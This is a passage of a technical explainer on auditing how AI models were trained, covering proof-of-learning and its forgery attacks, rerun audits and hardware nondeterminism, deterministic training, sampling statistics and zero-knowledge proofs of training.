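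Google also signs the programs itself. The design allows phones to require a second signature from an independent auditor, but Eichner and colleagues reported in a 2025 revision of their paper that the production system did not yet use this option. Some of the processing may also remain secret, because a program can load proprietary code that transforms each user's data separately. Differential privacy limits what the result reveals about a user regardless of what that code does, so an auditor can verify the privacy guarantee without seeing the code, but cannot determine from this what the model was taught.

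The phones' own data remain unverified, since most phones cannot attest to what their software did before the upload. An auditor also has little time to look at the data, because the keys expire after a set period (30 days in one example from Daly and colleagues) and the uploads then become unreadable. A regulator who opened an investigation a year later could still establish which programs had been allowed to run, but could no longer check what data they had processed.

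## What is proof-of-learning, and did it hold up?

A trainer that keeps a full training record can let an auditor repeat parts of the run and compare the results. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) named this idea and developed it into a complete scheme. The original version was insecure, but most later methods that rely on rerunning still use its basic design.

### How the scheme works

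1. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint every $k$ steps. It also records the settings, which data went into each batch, and a fingerprint of those data.
2. The trainer encrypts this record so that only the auditor can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The auditor checks the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, a statistical test shows whether they look random. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof-of-learning.
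4. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each pass through the data.
5. For each selected interval, the auditor obtains the data, compares them with the fingerprints, loads the first checkpoint and repeats the $k$ training steps.

The auditor accepts the interval if the repeated weights $W'$ are close enough to the recorded ones:

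$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

The test in step 3 can detect even a little training. In experiments with two image classifiers, it detected that the weights were no longer random after an average of seven training steps for one model and a single step for the other, when both were barely more accurate than guessing.

The auditor checks the largest weight changes because ordinary training tends to change the weights gradually, so a big jump is suspicious. One of the classifiers took 390 steps per pass. If its record contained one false jump, an auditor who checked one random step in each pass would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. Checking the step with the largest change would find it.

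### Why the auditor has to accept small differences

Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, or 78,000 steps. They then repeated the whole run with the same starting weights, settings and data order. The final weights of the two runs were about 96% as far apart as those of two models trained independently from different random starts. When the researchers instead repeated one step at a time, starting each step from the recorded weights, the figure was about 0.1%.

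The discrepancies come from tiny numerical differences in hardware and software, which add up over a long run. Software settings meant to remove these differences lowered the 96% to 57%, but slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. *OVIG* (2026), a newer scheme, also allows for slight differences between honest reruns on different devices.

An auditor therefore has to check short intervals and set $\delta$ above the largest discrepancy that honest training produces but well below the distance between unrelated models. In these experiments, one checkpoint per pass through the data was frequent enough, and many trainers already save checkpoints that often.

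### What the paper claimed about cost

Under the scheme, checking a record was supposed to take no more computation than training the model, and forging one was supposed to take at least as much. Jia and colleagues assumed that a forger would have the finished weights, the data and the settings, but not the random choices made during training.

Their main argument was that working backwards from the finished weights should not take a forger less computation than training, because each backward step requires computing at least one gradient, as a normal training step does. The forger could try to save work by taking fewer, larger steps. The researchers tested this on a small classifier of handwritten digits, going back 50 steps and repeating each experiment 35 times. With larger steps, the errors soon grew too big for the record to be valid.

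The paper's abstract says its analyses and experiments show that a forger needs to do at least as much work as an honest trainer. The body of the paper is more cautious and calls the claim about working backwards a conjecture, because the researchers knew of no way to prove it. The conjecture also covers only one family of methods. The experiments showed that the forgeries the researchers had thought of would fail, but did not rule out better ones.

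### From ownership disputes to regulation

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning mainly to settle who owns a model. A thief who copies the weights does not get the training history, so supposedly only the real owner can produce a record of the training. They also intended it for checking the work of outside computers hired to do part of the training. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) notes that a regulator could also use such a record to verify how a model was trained.

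But a regulator needs more from the record than a court settling an ownership dispute does. The court wants to know who trained the model, and the real owner has every reason to keep an honest record. A regulator usually knows who trained the model and wants to know whether the trainer is lying about how. Suppose a company trained on pirated books and then fabricated a record showing only licensed ones. The regulator would be just as deceived if the fabrication had taken twice as much work as the training. Jia and colleagues count a false record as "dishonest" only if it takes less work than training, so even a scheme that met both of their conditions would not have ruled out such a fabrication.

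The trainer may also be unwilling to cooperate. An owner whose model has been stolen benefits from showing the training record to a court. But a regulated trainer would probably not want to reveal its data, weights or settings, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which adapts proof-of-learning to checking whether large training runs follow rules.

### The scheme fails

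In 2022 and 2023, researchers got the scheme to accept false records that took less computation to produce than honest training. All seven original designers took part in the 2023 study. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 study also concluded that a provably secure version would require solving hard open problems in the theory of machine learning.

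The scheme had never been proven sound, so nothing guaranteed that its designers had considered every kind of forgery. Its tolerance for small discrepancies was another weakness, because an auditor cannot tell whether a small discrepancy came from the hardware or from a false entry. A stricter tolerance leaves less room for false entries, but one that is too strict rejects honest trainers.

A regulator should therefore give little weight to a pass under the 2021 scheme if the trainer had a reason to cheat. A failure is more informative, because an honest trainer's record should pass if the tolerance suits the hardware. The scheme can still catch honest mistakes, such as a record that lists the wrong data files.

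### Looking for traces of the data in the checkpoints

In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the idea more secure. They first modelled what a forger can do, then looked for a property that would distinguish honest records from all the forgeries they had modelled.

The property they settled on is how much the checkpoints reveal about the training data. In honest training, the data determine where the weights go. The researchers prove that in one of the two classes of forgery they consider, the link is weaker:

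$$I(D; T) > I(D'; T')$$

$D$ and $T$ are the data and the sequence of checkpoints in the honest record, and $D'$ and $T'$ are those in the forged one. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about one thing from another. In the second class, the data behind the record are not the kind the model was supposed to learn from. Chang and colleagues argue that the same test detects both classes.

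The auditor receives the checkpoints and the training software, but no training data. It starts from one of the checkpoints and trains on artificial images, adjusting the images until the model ends up near a later checkpoint in the record. It then trains new models on these images alone and tests those models on real images. An honest record should yield better artificial images, and so more accurate models.

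The proof assumes that, without using the finished weights, nobody can reach the same model with less computation than the honest trainer used. It also assumes that finding data that produce a chosen change in the weights takes more computation than carrying out the training step. This second assumption is close to the conjecture behind the 2021 scheme, so the new proof clarifies what security depends on but does not remove the doubt. The auditor must also be honest and have test images similar to the training data.

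Chang and colleagues tested three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 categories. For each combination, they compared one honest record with seven forged ones. With 100 artificial images, at least one forged record scored higher than the honest one for all three classifiers on CIFAR-10. With 500, the honest record always had the highest accuracy score, but it was only 7% to 19% higher than that of the best forgery. The margin was largest, at 41%, for the biggest classifier on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 images. The researchers think this suggests that the method suits large models, but they have not applied it to language models and expect the amount of computation the auditor needs to be a problem there. They also say that a real deployment may need a strict proof that the implementation is secure.

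A more basic difficulty for a regulator is that the method picks the best of several competing records. That makes sense when two companies claim the same model, but a regulator usually has one record from one trainer and nothing to compare it with. The method also tests only whether the data were of the right general kind. If a hospital trained on 1,000 uncleared patient records along with millions of similar cleared ones, the artificial data would probably look the same with or without the uncleared ones.

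### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao and colleagues aim to make cheating earn less than honest work, instead of trying to stop every forgery. They consider this enough because they assume that trainers are rational and want to be paid for training a model. Their system is meant for blockchains, shared public ledgers on which strangers could be paid for useful computing.

The system divides training into stages. The trainer must use random seeds that the system assigns, and publishes a hash of the weights after each stage. The auditor then picks some stages at random and repeats them. Because the seeds fix the random choices, the repeated stages differ from the originals only through rounding differences between machines. The researchers propose to handle these with high numerical precision and a very small tolerance.

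Suppose the payment is $R$, honest training costs $M$, and the auditor checks $\alpha$ stages. If there is no fine and no competition from other trainers, a trainer who does a share $\rho$ of the stages honestly and fakes the rest at no cost can expect to earn roughly

$$\rho^{\alpha} R - \rho M$$

With $R = 2M$, as in the experiments, an honest trainer makes a profit of $M$. If the auditor checks ten stages, a trainer who fakes a tenth of the work gets paid about 35% of the time and loses $0.2M$ on average. Honest training is still the most profitable choice when the auditor checks only one stage.

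Auditors need incentives too. If the system works and nobody cheats, a paid auditor can save money by approving everything without checking it, which makes cheating safe again. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the trainer run some stages with a different permitted seed, which does not harm the model, and pay auditors for identifying those stages. Five auditors check the same stages, and the system accepts what most of them report.

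In tests on CIFAR and on handwritten digits, training had 1,000 stages, and each of five auditors checked 50 of them. This took each auditor 6.1% of the training time, or about 30% for all five together.

The guarantee assumes that the trainer has nothing to gain except the payment. A trainer who fakes 10 of the 1,000 stages would still pass 50 checks about 60% of the time. That risk isn't worth taking just to save 1% of the computing cost. But if the trainer used those ten stages to hide something worth more than about 1.3 times the whole cost of training, cheating would be profitable on average. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer may have outside reasons to want a different model, and leave a detailed answer to future work. A regulator could make cheating unprofitable with large fines. The assumption looks much weaker between rival states, where no one can collect a fine and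 the hidden advantage may be military.

### Random checks with a stated error rate

Other recent schemes also use random checks, but aim to detect false records whatever the trainer's motives. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has the trainer commit to its checkpoints after every pass, before anyone randomly selects the intervals to be checked. The minimum chance of catching a fabricated interval is then calculated in the same way as the chance of finding an uncleared patient record in a random sample. With 30 checks, this minimum is about 96% if 10% of the intervals are entirely fabricated, and about 26% if 1% are.

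This bound covers fabricated intervals but not every kind of false claim, and the comparison still uses a tolerance. The models had at most 500,000 weights. Each set of checks took under 1.5 seconds, but the auditor also had to train its own reference model, which brought the total work to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of repeating the training once. Jia and colleagues had wanted checking to take less work than training.

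In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) combine random checks with extra attention to steps that look unusual, somewhat as the 2021 scheme did. They tested this on language model fine-tuning, using reruns that match the original training exactly. Compared with purely random checks, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two settings with a falsified learning rate, but took 38% longer for another type of falsification that left fewer visible signs. The researchers used their knowledge of the falsifications to decide how many checks to make, which a real auditor could not do.

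### What the auditor gets to see

To repeat a training step, the auditor needs the data that went into it. Jia and colleagues let the trainer keep its data private until the auditor asks for particular batches, but this protects fewer people than one might expect. If the auditor reruns a share $q$ of the steps in each pass, and training makes $E$ passes through the data, the share of all records that the auditor will see is

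$$1 - (1-q)^E$$

Suppose a hospital trains on 10 million patient records and the auditor reruns 5% of the steps. If the training makes one pass, the auditor sees 500,000 records. With ten passes it sees about 4 million, because the batches it checks contain different patients on each pass. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, which made 200 passes, rerunning just one step per pass would expose 40% of the images. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, each stage was a full pass, so each of the five auditors would need the complete dataset to check even one stage.

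The auditor also sees the weights and settings. Jia and colleagues suggest that the two sides could use multi-party computation to keep the data confidential, though this would add overhead. Liu and Sharma's system instead reruns a sample of steps on the trainer's own machines, so the auditor does not need the data, but the risk of tampering described earlier remains. Liu and Sharma report that checking 1% of steps slowed the training of a model with 2 billion weights by at most 19%.

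Chang and colleagues present their method as an answer to privacy law, since it avoids sending any training data. But it works only because the checkpoints contain recoverable information about that data. An auditor who can construct realistic artificial records from a hospital's checkpoints might also learn something about the real patients, and Chang and colleagues do not measure how much.

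## Can an auditor rerun part of the training and get the same result?

An auditor can now repeat a training step on a different machine and get exactly the same weights, but usually only if the trainer prepared for this from the start. Otherwise the results differ slightly, and the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept. That tolerance was a weak point of the 2021 proof-of-learning scheme. Later methods either remove the differences or use evidence that is unaffected by them.

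### Why two machines disagree

Computers store most of the numbers in a training run in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Every addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \;\to\; 100 + 0.4 \;\to\; 100$$

$$100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \;\to\; 100 + 0.8 \;\to\; 101$$

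Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. With 32-bit numbers, adding them in two different orders gives sums that differ by only about 0.000002. After rounding to 16 bits, the sums are 23.390625 and 23.375.

Most training is done on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among thousands of small units and then combine the partial results. Different GPU models have different numbers of units, so they split the sum differently. The order of addition can also change when the trainer uses more GPUs or when the software uses a different routine. Even on a single GPU, the order can depend on which unit finishes first.

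*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further reasons a rerun can give a different result. When a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, it may round once or twice. Apple's GPUs treat the smallest numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them. The same random seed also produces different random numbers on different platforms, so the auditor needs the trainer's random number generator as well as the seed.

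These differences grow during training. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 8 billion weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips, using 4-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic. Both runs had the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. With the manufacturers' standard software, the losses differed from the first step. Over 200 steps on educational web text, the median difference was 0.75% and the largest was 13%.

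### Looking for traces of the declared data

Choi and colleagues' Proof-of-Training-Data method allows for small differences between reruns. It adds tests that take little enough computation to run on every stretch of training between two checkpoints, so the auditor can rerun only the suspicious ones.

Before training, the trainer calculates the random seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1), H(d_2), \dots, H(d_a), r\big)$$

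Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples, and $r$ is a random number that the trainer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character in one document changes both completely. To declare a different dataset later, a trainer would need checkpoints that fit that dataset's order. Choi and colleagues argue that finding such a match by trial and error is practically impossible. The auditor can recalculate the seed from the hashes of the examples without seeing the examples.

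The auditor then tests whether the checkpoints show the expected memorisation. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the measure is

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out examples} - \text{loss on } d$$

If the average loss on text that the trainer held back from training is 3.2 and the loss on a declared text is 2.9, the memorisation is 0.3. Memorisation should rise sharply at the first checkpoint after the part of training in which the trainer says it used that text.

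Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and in Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. Pythia's developer had published the exact order of the models' training data. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was small.

An auditor can use the same measure to check whether the trainer skipped some of the declared data. Suppose 10% of the held-out texts have a jump below a certain value, but only 4% of the declared texts do. Skipped texts should behave like held-out ones, so if the trainer had skipped half the declared texts, at least 5% of the declared texts should have fallen below that value. The trainer can therefore have skipped at most about 40%. In the GPT-2 experiments, this test distinguished stretches with no data left out from stretches with as little as 5% left out, using only 1% of the examples. A high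 result does not prove that anything is missing, but the auditor can use it to choose which stretch to rerun.

Undeclared additions are harder to find because the auditor cannot test whether the model has memorised unknown texts. When the researchers added 5% undeclared computer code to a single stretch of training, the weights changed by a suspiciously large amount, and a rerun confirmed the discrepancy. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss a small addition to a few stretches. This is its most important limit, because a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger.

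The new tests use 1.3% as much computation as the training itself, not counting reruns. Choi and colleagues describe them as a toolkit without a proof of security. They also leave open whether the memorisation test works on models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can memorise. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, now a standard stage in training leading models, because the model generates much of the data as it learns. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also points out this gap.

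### Copying the trainer's rounding decisions

An exact match would give the auditor much stronger evidence, since even one undeclared document in a rerun step should change the result. Srivastava and colleagues achieve this with a log of rounding decisions:

1. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs, such as 64-bit numbers for a 32-bit model. Differences between GPUs then begin in the extra digits.
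2. After each layer's calculation, the software rounds the result to 32 bits, which usually removes the difference.
3. Occasionally two GPUs land on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If one calculates 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, for example, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. When a result is near a boundary, the trainer's software records whether it rounded up or down.
4. The auditor repeats the training and, where its own result is also near the boundary, rounds in the recorded direction.

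The researchers tested this on an image classifier with 23 million weights, trained from scratch, and on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Shakespeare. The trainer and auditor ended with identical weights in every pairing across three types of NVIDIA GPU. Training took 20% to 40% longer for the trainer and 30% to 70% longer for the auditor.

Storage is the main drawback. After compression, the log took about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 megabytes for the image classifier. A full run of 100 passes through the classifier's data has about 78,000 steps, so its log would fill more than 7 terabytes. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 entries per step, but nobody could tell in advance which ones.

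A dishonest trainer could falsify the log. Srivastava and colleagues expect this to give the trainer little influence over the model, because the auditor follows the log only when its own result is close to a boundary. They leave a full analysis to future work. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) object in *Verde* that nothing guarantees the differences between GPUs will stay within the extra digits. Their software, RepOps, needs no log because it makes every GPU add numbers in the same order.

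### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If the auditor's final weights do not match the trainer's, a court needs to find out who is wrong without repeating the whole run. Srivastava and colleagues call their approach "optimistic" because everyone accepts the trainer's result unless an auditor challenges it. To settle a challenge, each side puts the hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree. They compare the two trees from the root down to find the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about 15 comparisons for 18,000 checkpoints. A judge then needs to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

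Verde goes further and narrows the disagreement to one operation, such as the multiplication of two tables of numbers. It is for customers who hire two companies to train the same model and get two different results:

1. Each company sends a referee the hashes of a set of evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee finds the first interval in which the two runs diverge.
2. The companies rerun that interval with more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until the referee has identified one training step. If they use 20 intervals each time, three rounds are enough for a run of 8,000 steps.
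3. Each company sends hashes covering the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
4. If the companies disagree about an input or the structure of the model, the referee can settle the matter from the agreed design and the earlier hashes. If they disagree about the output, the referee carries out that one operation.

With 20 checkpoints per round, each company reruns less than 6% of the training, and storing the checkpoints of a model with 8 billion weights takes a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints, each company reruns about 1% of the training, but storage takes a few terabytes. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

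The referee will always accept an honest company's result, but if both companies are dishonest, it will accept one of their false results. A regulator would also struggle to find a second company, because that company would have to train the whole model and so see all the data. Gensyn, the company behind Verde, describes a variant that needs less computation, in which a checker reruns one randomly chosen interval and a cheat pays a large penalty (Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*). This deters cheating only if the trainer cares more about the penalty than about whatever it wants to hide. So far, Gensyn has used Verde to verify models' judgements in a prediction market, a much smaller task than checking a training run.

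### What an exact match costs now

*DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training, which gives the same result every time on the same machines, as increasingly standard in industry. Developers use it because it helps them find bugs. It can slow attention, one of the main calculations in a language model, by up to 37.9%, though DASH's method recovers part of that loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, describes deterministic software for the entire training process "with minimal performance overhead". An auditor could benefit from such software even though the developer built it for its own purposes.

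But these guarantees may not hold on other machines. The deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used training library, covers only one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). Matching results across different hardware generally costs more:

| Software | Where reruns match | Added cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Megatron Core, as reported by Rhyner and colleagues | Same hardware and same division of work | 2% |
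| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 20–40% |
| RepOps in 2025, model with 1 billion weights (Arun and colleagues) | Different NVIDIA GPUs, one at a time | 67% on a data-centre GPU, 374% on a smaller one |
| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and different numbers of GPUs | 12–61% on larger batches, up to 77% on smaller ones |
| RepOps in 2026, Open-1B (Donaghy and colleagues) | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | About 400% |

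The researchers used different models and number formats, so the costs are only roughly comparable.

4-bit numbers have so few digits that adding them often requires no rounding, and without rounding the order of addition doesn't affect the result. CertiSum checks whether each sum avoided rounding and recalculates the others exactly. It produced identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips after 200 steps, but the tests used at most four GPUs at a time.

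Open-1B is a complete model with 1.6 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens in 28 days on 48 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on a single computer and compare the hashes. Replaying the whole run on one GPU of the same type would take more than three and a half years, so Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the work among many volunteers. The starting weights come from a published seed, which rules out an undeclared earlier phase of training. But Open-1B avoids the privacy problem only by making all its data public, which a hospital could not do.

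In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips round and add numbers. An auditor can use this to reproduce those chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, without the trainer having to change its software. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in training, but the auditor would still have to reproduce the remaining operations in some other way.

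### How many steps to check

Suppose that 1% of the training steps are false and that the auditor would recognise each of them on a rerun. The chance that 300 randomly chosen steps include none of the false ones is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

Rerunning 300 steps therefore gives the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one false step. The number of steps needed hardly depends on the length of the run. Open-1B had 80,957 steps, so 300 of them are only 0.4% of the training. But the number needed rises quickly as the share of false steps shrinks, to about 3,000 if 0.1% are false. If only one step is false, the auditor has to rerun 95% of the training to have a 95% chance of finding it.

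One percent of the Open-1B training run is 4 billion tokens, or roughly 30,000 novels. An auditor who checked 300 steps and found nothing wrong would have good evidence against undeclared training on that scale. But if the undeclared data filled only 0.1% of the steps, or about 3,000 novels' worth, the same check would miss it 74% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the auditor can rerun any step on its own, which requires the weights from just before it. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, the auditor has to rerun whole intervals, and false steps may be concentrated in a few of them. Open-1B has about 810 such intervals. If eight of them contain all the false steps, the auditor must rerun about 250 intervals, or 31% of the training, for the same 95% chance.

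Saving a checkpoint before every step would take far too much storage for a large model. After each pass through the data, once the trainer has committed to its checkpoints, *SciCheck* chooses which intervals to check. It uses a random number that did not exist before the trainer committed, such as the hash of the next block in a public blockchain. To save storage, the trainer keeps the checkpoints for the chosen intervals and deletes the rest.

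The arithmetic also depends on this order of events, because a trainer that could predict which steps the auditor would choose would make sure those steps were honest. The auditor must also be certain to recognise a false step. Requiring an exact match nearly ensures this, but allowing a tolerance does not. The record must describe one continuous run, from starting weights that the auditor has checked to the model the trainer released. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also accounting for the trainer's total computation, so that little is left over for fabricating a record.

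### Who may hold the data for a rerun

If a hospital trains a model on batches of 1,000 patient records, an auditor who reruns 300 training steps may handle the records of up to 300,000 people, as well as the model's weights.

The simplest option is for the auditor to rerun the training, as in Proof-of-Training-Data, but the hardware can be very expensive. Srivastava and colleagues note that their method works only if the trainer is willing to show the auditor the weights. They imagine competing companies auditing each other, but a company with a secret data recipe would probably refuse.

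The rerun could also take place in a neutral facility, an isolated group of computers that both sides trust. The trainer would give the auditor only hashes in advance, then bring the data and weights to the facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that partial reruns in such a facility were one to five years away.

The data could also stay at the trainer's site, with the auditor watching the rerun there. The inexpensive software that guarantees a match only on the same machines would then be enough. For auditors who lack the hardware, Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer rerun a chosen stretch of training and save checkpoints closer together. The trainer would repeat this on shorter stretches until one is small enough for the auditor to check. This exposes much less data, but the auditor relies on machines the trainer controls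 in the earlier rounds.

Exact matching across different hardware could reduce that reliance, because the auditor could bring its own computer into the building and leave without taking the data. This seems feasible for a model the size of Open-1B. At the speed of the original run, one GPU would take about 22 minutes per step, or nearly five days for 300 steps. Leading models are far larger, so an auditor would need many more GPUs or much more time.

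## Can a zero-knowledge proof show how a model was trained without showing the data?

A trainer can prove that it trained a model on data it committed to in advance, without showing anyone the data or the weights. The proof covers every training step, whereas an auditor who reruns a random sample of steps can miss a few false ones. But such proofs take so much computation that researchers have mostly tested them on small models, often for only a single training step. Proofs about finished models take far less computation and now work for models with up to 400 billion weights, but they do not show what data the trainer used.

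### Convincing someone without telling them the secret

Suppose Anna has a red pen and a green pen, and Ben, who is colour-blind, suspects that they are the same colour. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them again, and Anna says whether he swapped them. If the pens were identical, she could only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is

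$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx \text{one in a million}$$

After 20 correct answers, Ben can be almost certain that the pens differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red. He knew each time whether he had swapped them, so he could have predicted every honest answer, and he learned nothing else from the answers.

A zero-knowledge proof of a computation also relies on random challenges. The trainer commits to the numbers in the computation, and the auditor asks for checks at points the trainer could not predict. A false computation would almost certainly fail one of these checks. Instead of relying on a live auditor, the trainer can calculate the challenges from a hash of its own commitments, which produces a file that anyone can check later.

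Many of the systems described here produce a zk-SNARK, a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. Liang and colleagues point out that this lets others verify the certificate without owning the trainer's computers.

### Turning a training run into equations

ZkAudit, the protocol that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues designed, breaks a training run into batches and proves each one:

1. The trainer commits to each training example, sorts the commitments and publishes them.
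2. It uses public random numbers to set the order of the examples, so it cannot pick a convenient order itself.
3. For each batch, it proves that it correctly calculated the model's predictions, the gradient and the new weights.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

Training starts from random weights or those of a public model. Each proof connects the weights before a step to the weights after it, so the proofs form a chain from the starting weights to the final model.

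Most of a training step consists of multiplications and additions, which are easy to write as equations. If a weight is 3 and an input is 2, the trainer has to show that three committed numbers satisfy $3 \times 2 = 6$. The auditor learns only that the equation holds, not what the numbers are. Fractions are harder to write as equations, as are the parts of a neural network that do more than multiply and add.

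### Why rounding costs so much

Proof systems work with whole numbers, but training uses fractions. The trainer therefore multiplies every number by a fixed scale factor and rounds the result. With a factor of 1,000, a gradient of 0.347 becomes 347 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 10. Their product is 3,470, which contains the factor twice, so the software divides it by 1,000 and rounds the result to 3. The trainer must prove that it rounded correctly.

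Division is not a basic operation in these proof systems. To show that $b$ is $n/m$ rounded to the nearest whole number, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use the equation

$$2n + m = 2mb + e, \qquad 0 \le e < 2m$$

In the example, $n$ is 3,470, $m$ is 1,000 and $b$ is 3, so the equation is $7{,}940 = 6{,}000 + 1{,}940$. The remainder $e$ is 1,940, which is in the permitted range. If the trainer claimed an answer of 4, $e$ would have to be −60, and if it claimed 2, $e$ would have to be 3,940. Both are outside the range, so only 3 works. Each rounding requires an equation and a range check, and a training step includes a very large number of roundings.

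Rounding down would be simpler, but it can stop a model from learning. If the gradient is 0.08, the product is 800, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.8. This rounds down to 0, so the weight does not change. Rounding also matters when a finished model is used. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested a small image classifier, the right label was among its top five guesses 70.4% of the time with rounding to the nearest number and 59.1% with rounding down.

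A larger scale factor keeps more precision but makes the proof slower, because the range checks use tables of permitted values that grow with the precision. For one image and one training step, proving took 47.5 seconds with a scale factor of 4,096 and 328 seconds with a factor of 32,768. With the larger factor, the accuracy of three image classifiers came within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary training.

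Adding whole numbers in a different order gives the same result, so using them avoids the rounding differences between GPUs that complicate reruns. But the trainer has to use whole-number arithmetic during training, so a company that trained its model with ordinary floating-point numbers could not use ZkAudit to prove that run afterwards.

### Functions that are not sums or products

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. No combination of a few additions and multiplications does this. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, solve the problem by having the trainer commit to two extra numbers for each input $z$. One is its size without the sign, $z'$, and the other is a marker $s$, which is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. The input and the output $y$ must then satisfy

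$$z = z'(2s - 1), \qquad y = z's$$

If $z$ is −7, then $z'$ is 7 and $s$ is 0, so the equations give $7 \times (-1) = -7$ and an output of 0. If $z$ is 7, then $s$ is 1 and the output is 7.

A third equation covers the gradient, which training passes backwards through the network. It must pass through unchanged where $s$ is 1 and become zero where $s$ is 0, so $g_z = g_y s$. The auditor can check all three equations at once by picking a random number $r$ and testing whether

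$$\big(z - z'(2s-1)\big) + \big(y - z's\big)\, r + \big(g_z - g_y s\big)\, r^2 = 0$$

If any of the three equations is false, at most two values of $r$ make this total zero. There are so many possible values that picking one of them by chance is practically impossible.

The same method can combine many more equations. Once the trainer has committed to all the intermediate numbers, the proof doesn't depend on the order in which it calculated them. Sun and colleagues therefore stack similar operations from different layers and training steps and prove them together, which suits the way GPUs work.

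Softmax is harder. It turns a list of scores $x_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The trainer can prove that the exponentials are correct by showing that each input-output pair appears in a public table. The division needs more care. In an example from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the exponentials are 0.5 and 1, so the probabilities should be one third and two thirds. With a scale factor of 1,000, the exponentials become 500 and 1,000, which sum to 1,500.

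- If the software divides each exponential by the sum, it gets 0 and 1 instead of 333 and 667.
- If it first divides the sum by 1,000, it rounds 1.5 to 2 and gets 250 and 500, which add up to only three quarters of what they should.
- If it first multiplies the exponentials by another 1,000, it gets the right answers, 333 and 667, but has to handle much larger numbers.

ZkAudit does the last of these, and also subtracts the largest score from all the others to keep the exponentials small. When the researchers removed their version of softmax, training failed altogether. They note that zkDL and Kaizen, another system for proving training, leave softmax out and use a simpler measure of error. Designers of language models usually cannot leave it out, because attention also uses softmax in every layer. In Liang and colleagues' tests on language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, softmax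 took 56% to 64% of the proving time.

### Three statements that are easy to confuse

Trainers can use zero-knowledge proofs to support three different statements about a model:

- **Proof of training:** the trainer produced these committed weights by running a declared procedure on committed data.
- **Proof of a score:** these committed weights reach a certain score on a test.
- **Proof of an answer:** these committed weights produced a particular answer to a particular prompt.

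Only a proof of training shows where a model's weights came from. A company could truthfully prove that a model achieved certain scores and gave certain answers, even if it had trained that model on stolen hospital records.

### Proofs of training

Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023. They worked with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier with one layer of weights. According to Liang and colleagues, the proof for a model with about 1,000 weights takes ten minutes to generate, after about an hour spent on commitments. The proof is 350 megabytes, and checking it takes 30 seconds.

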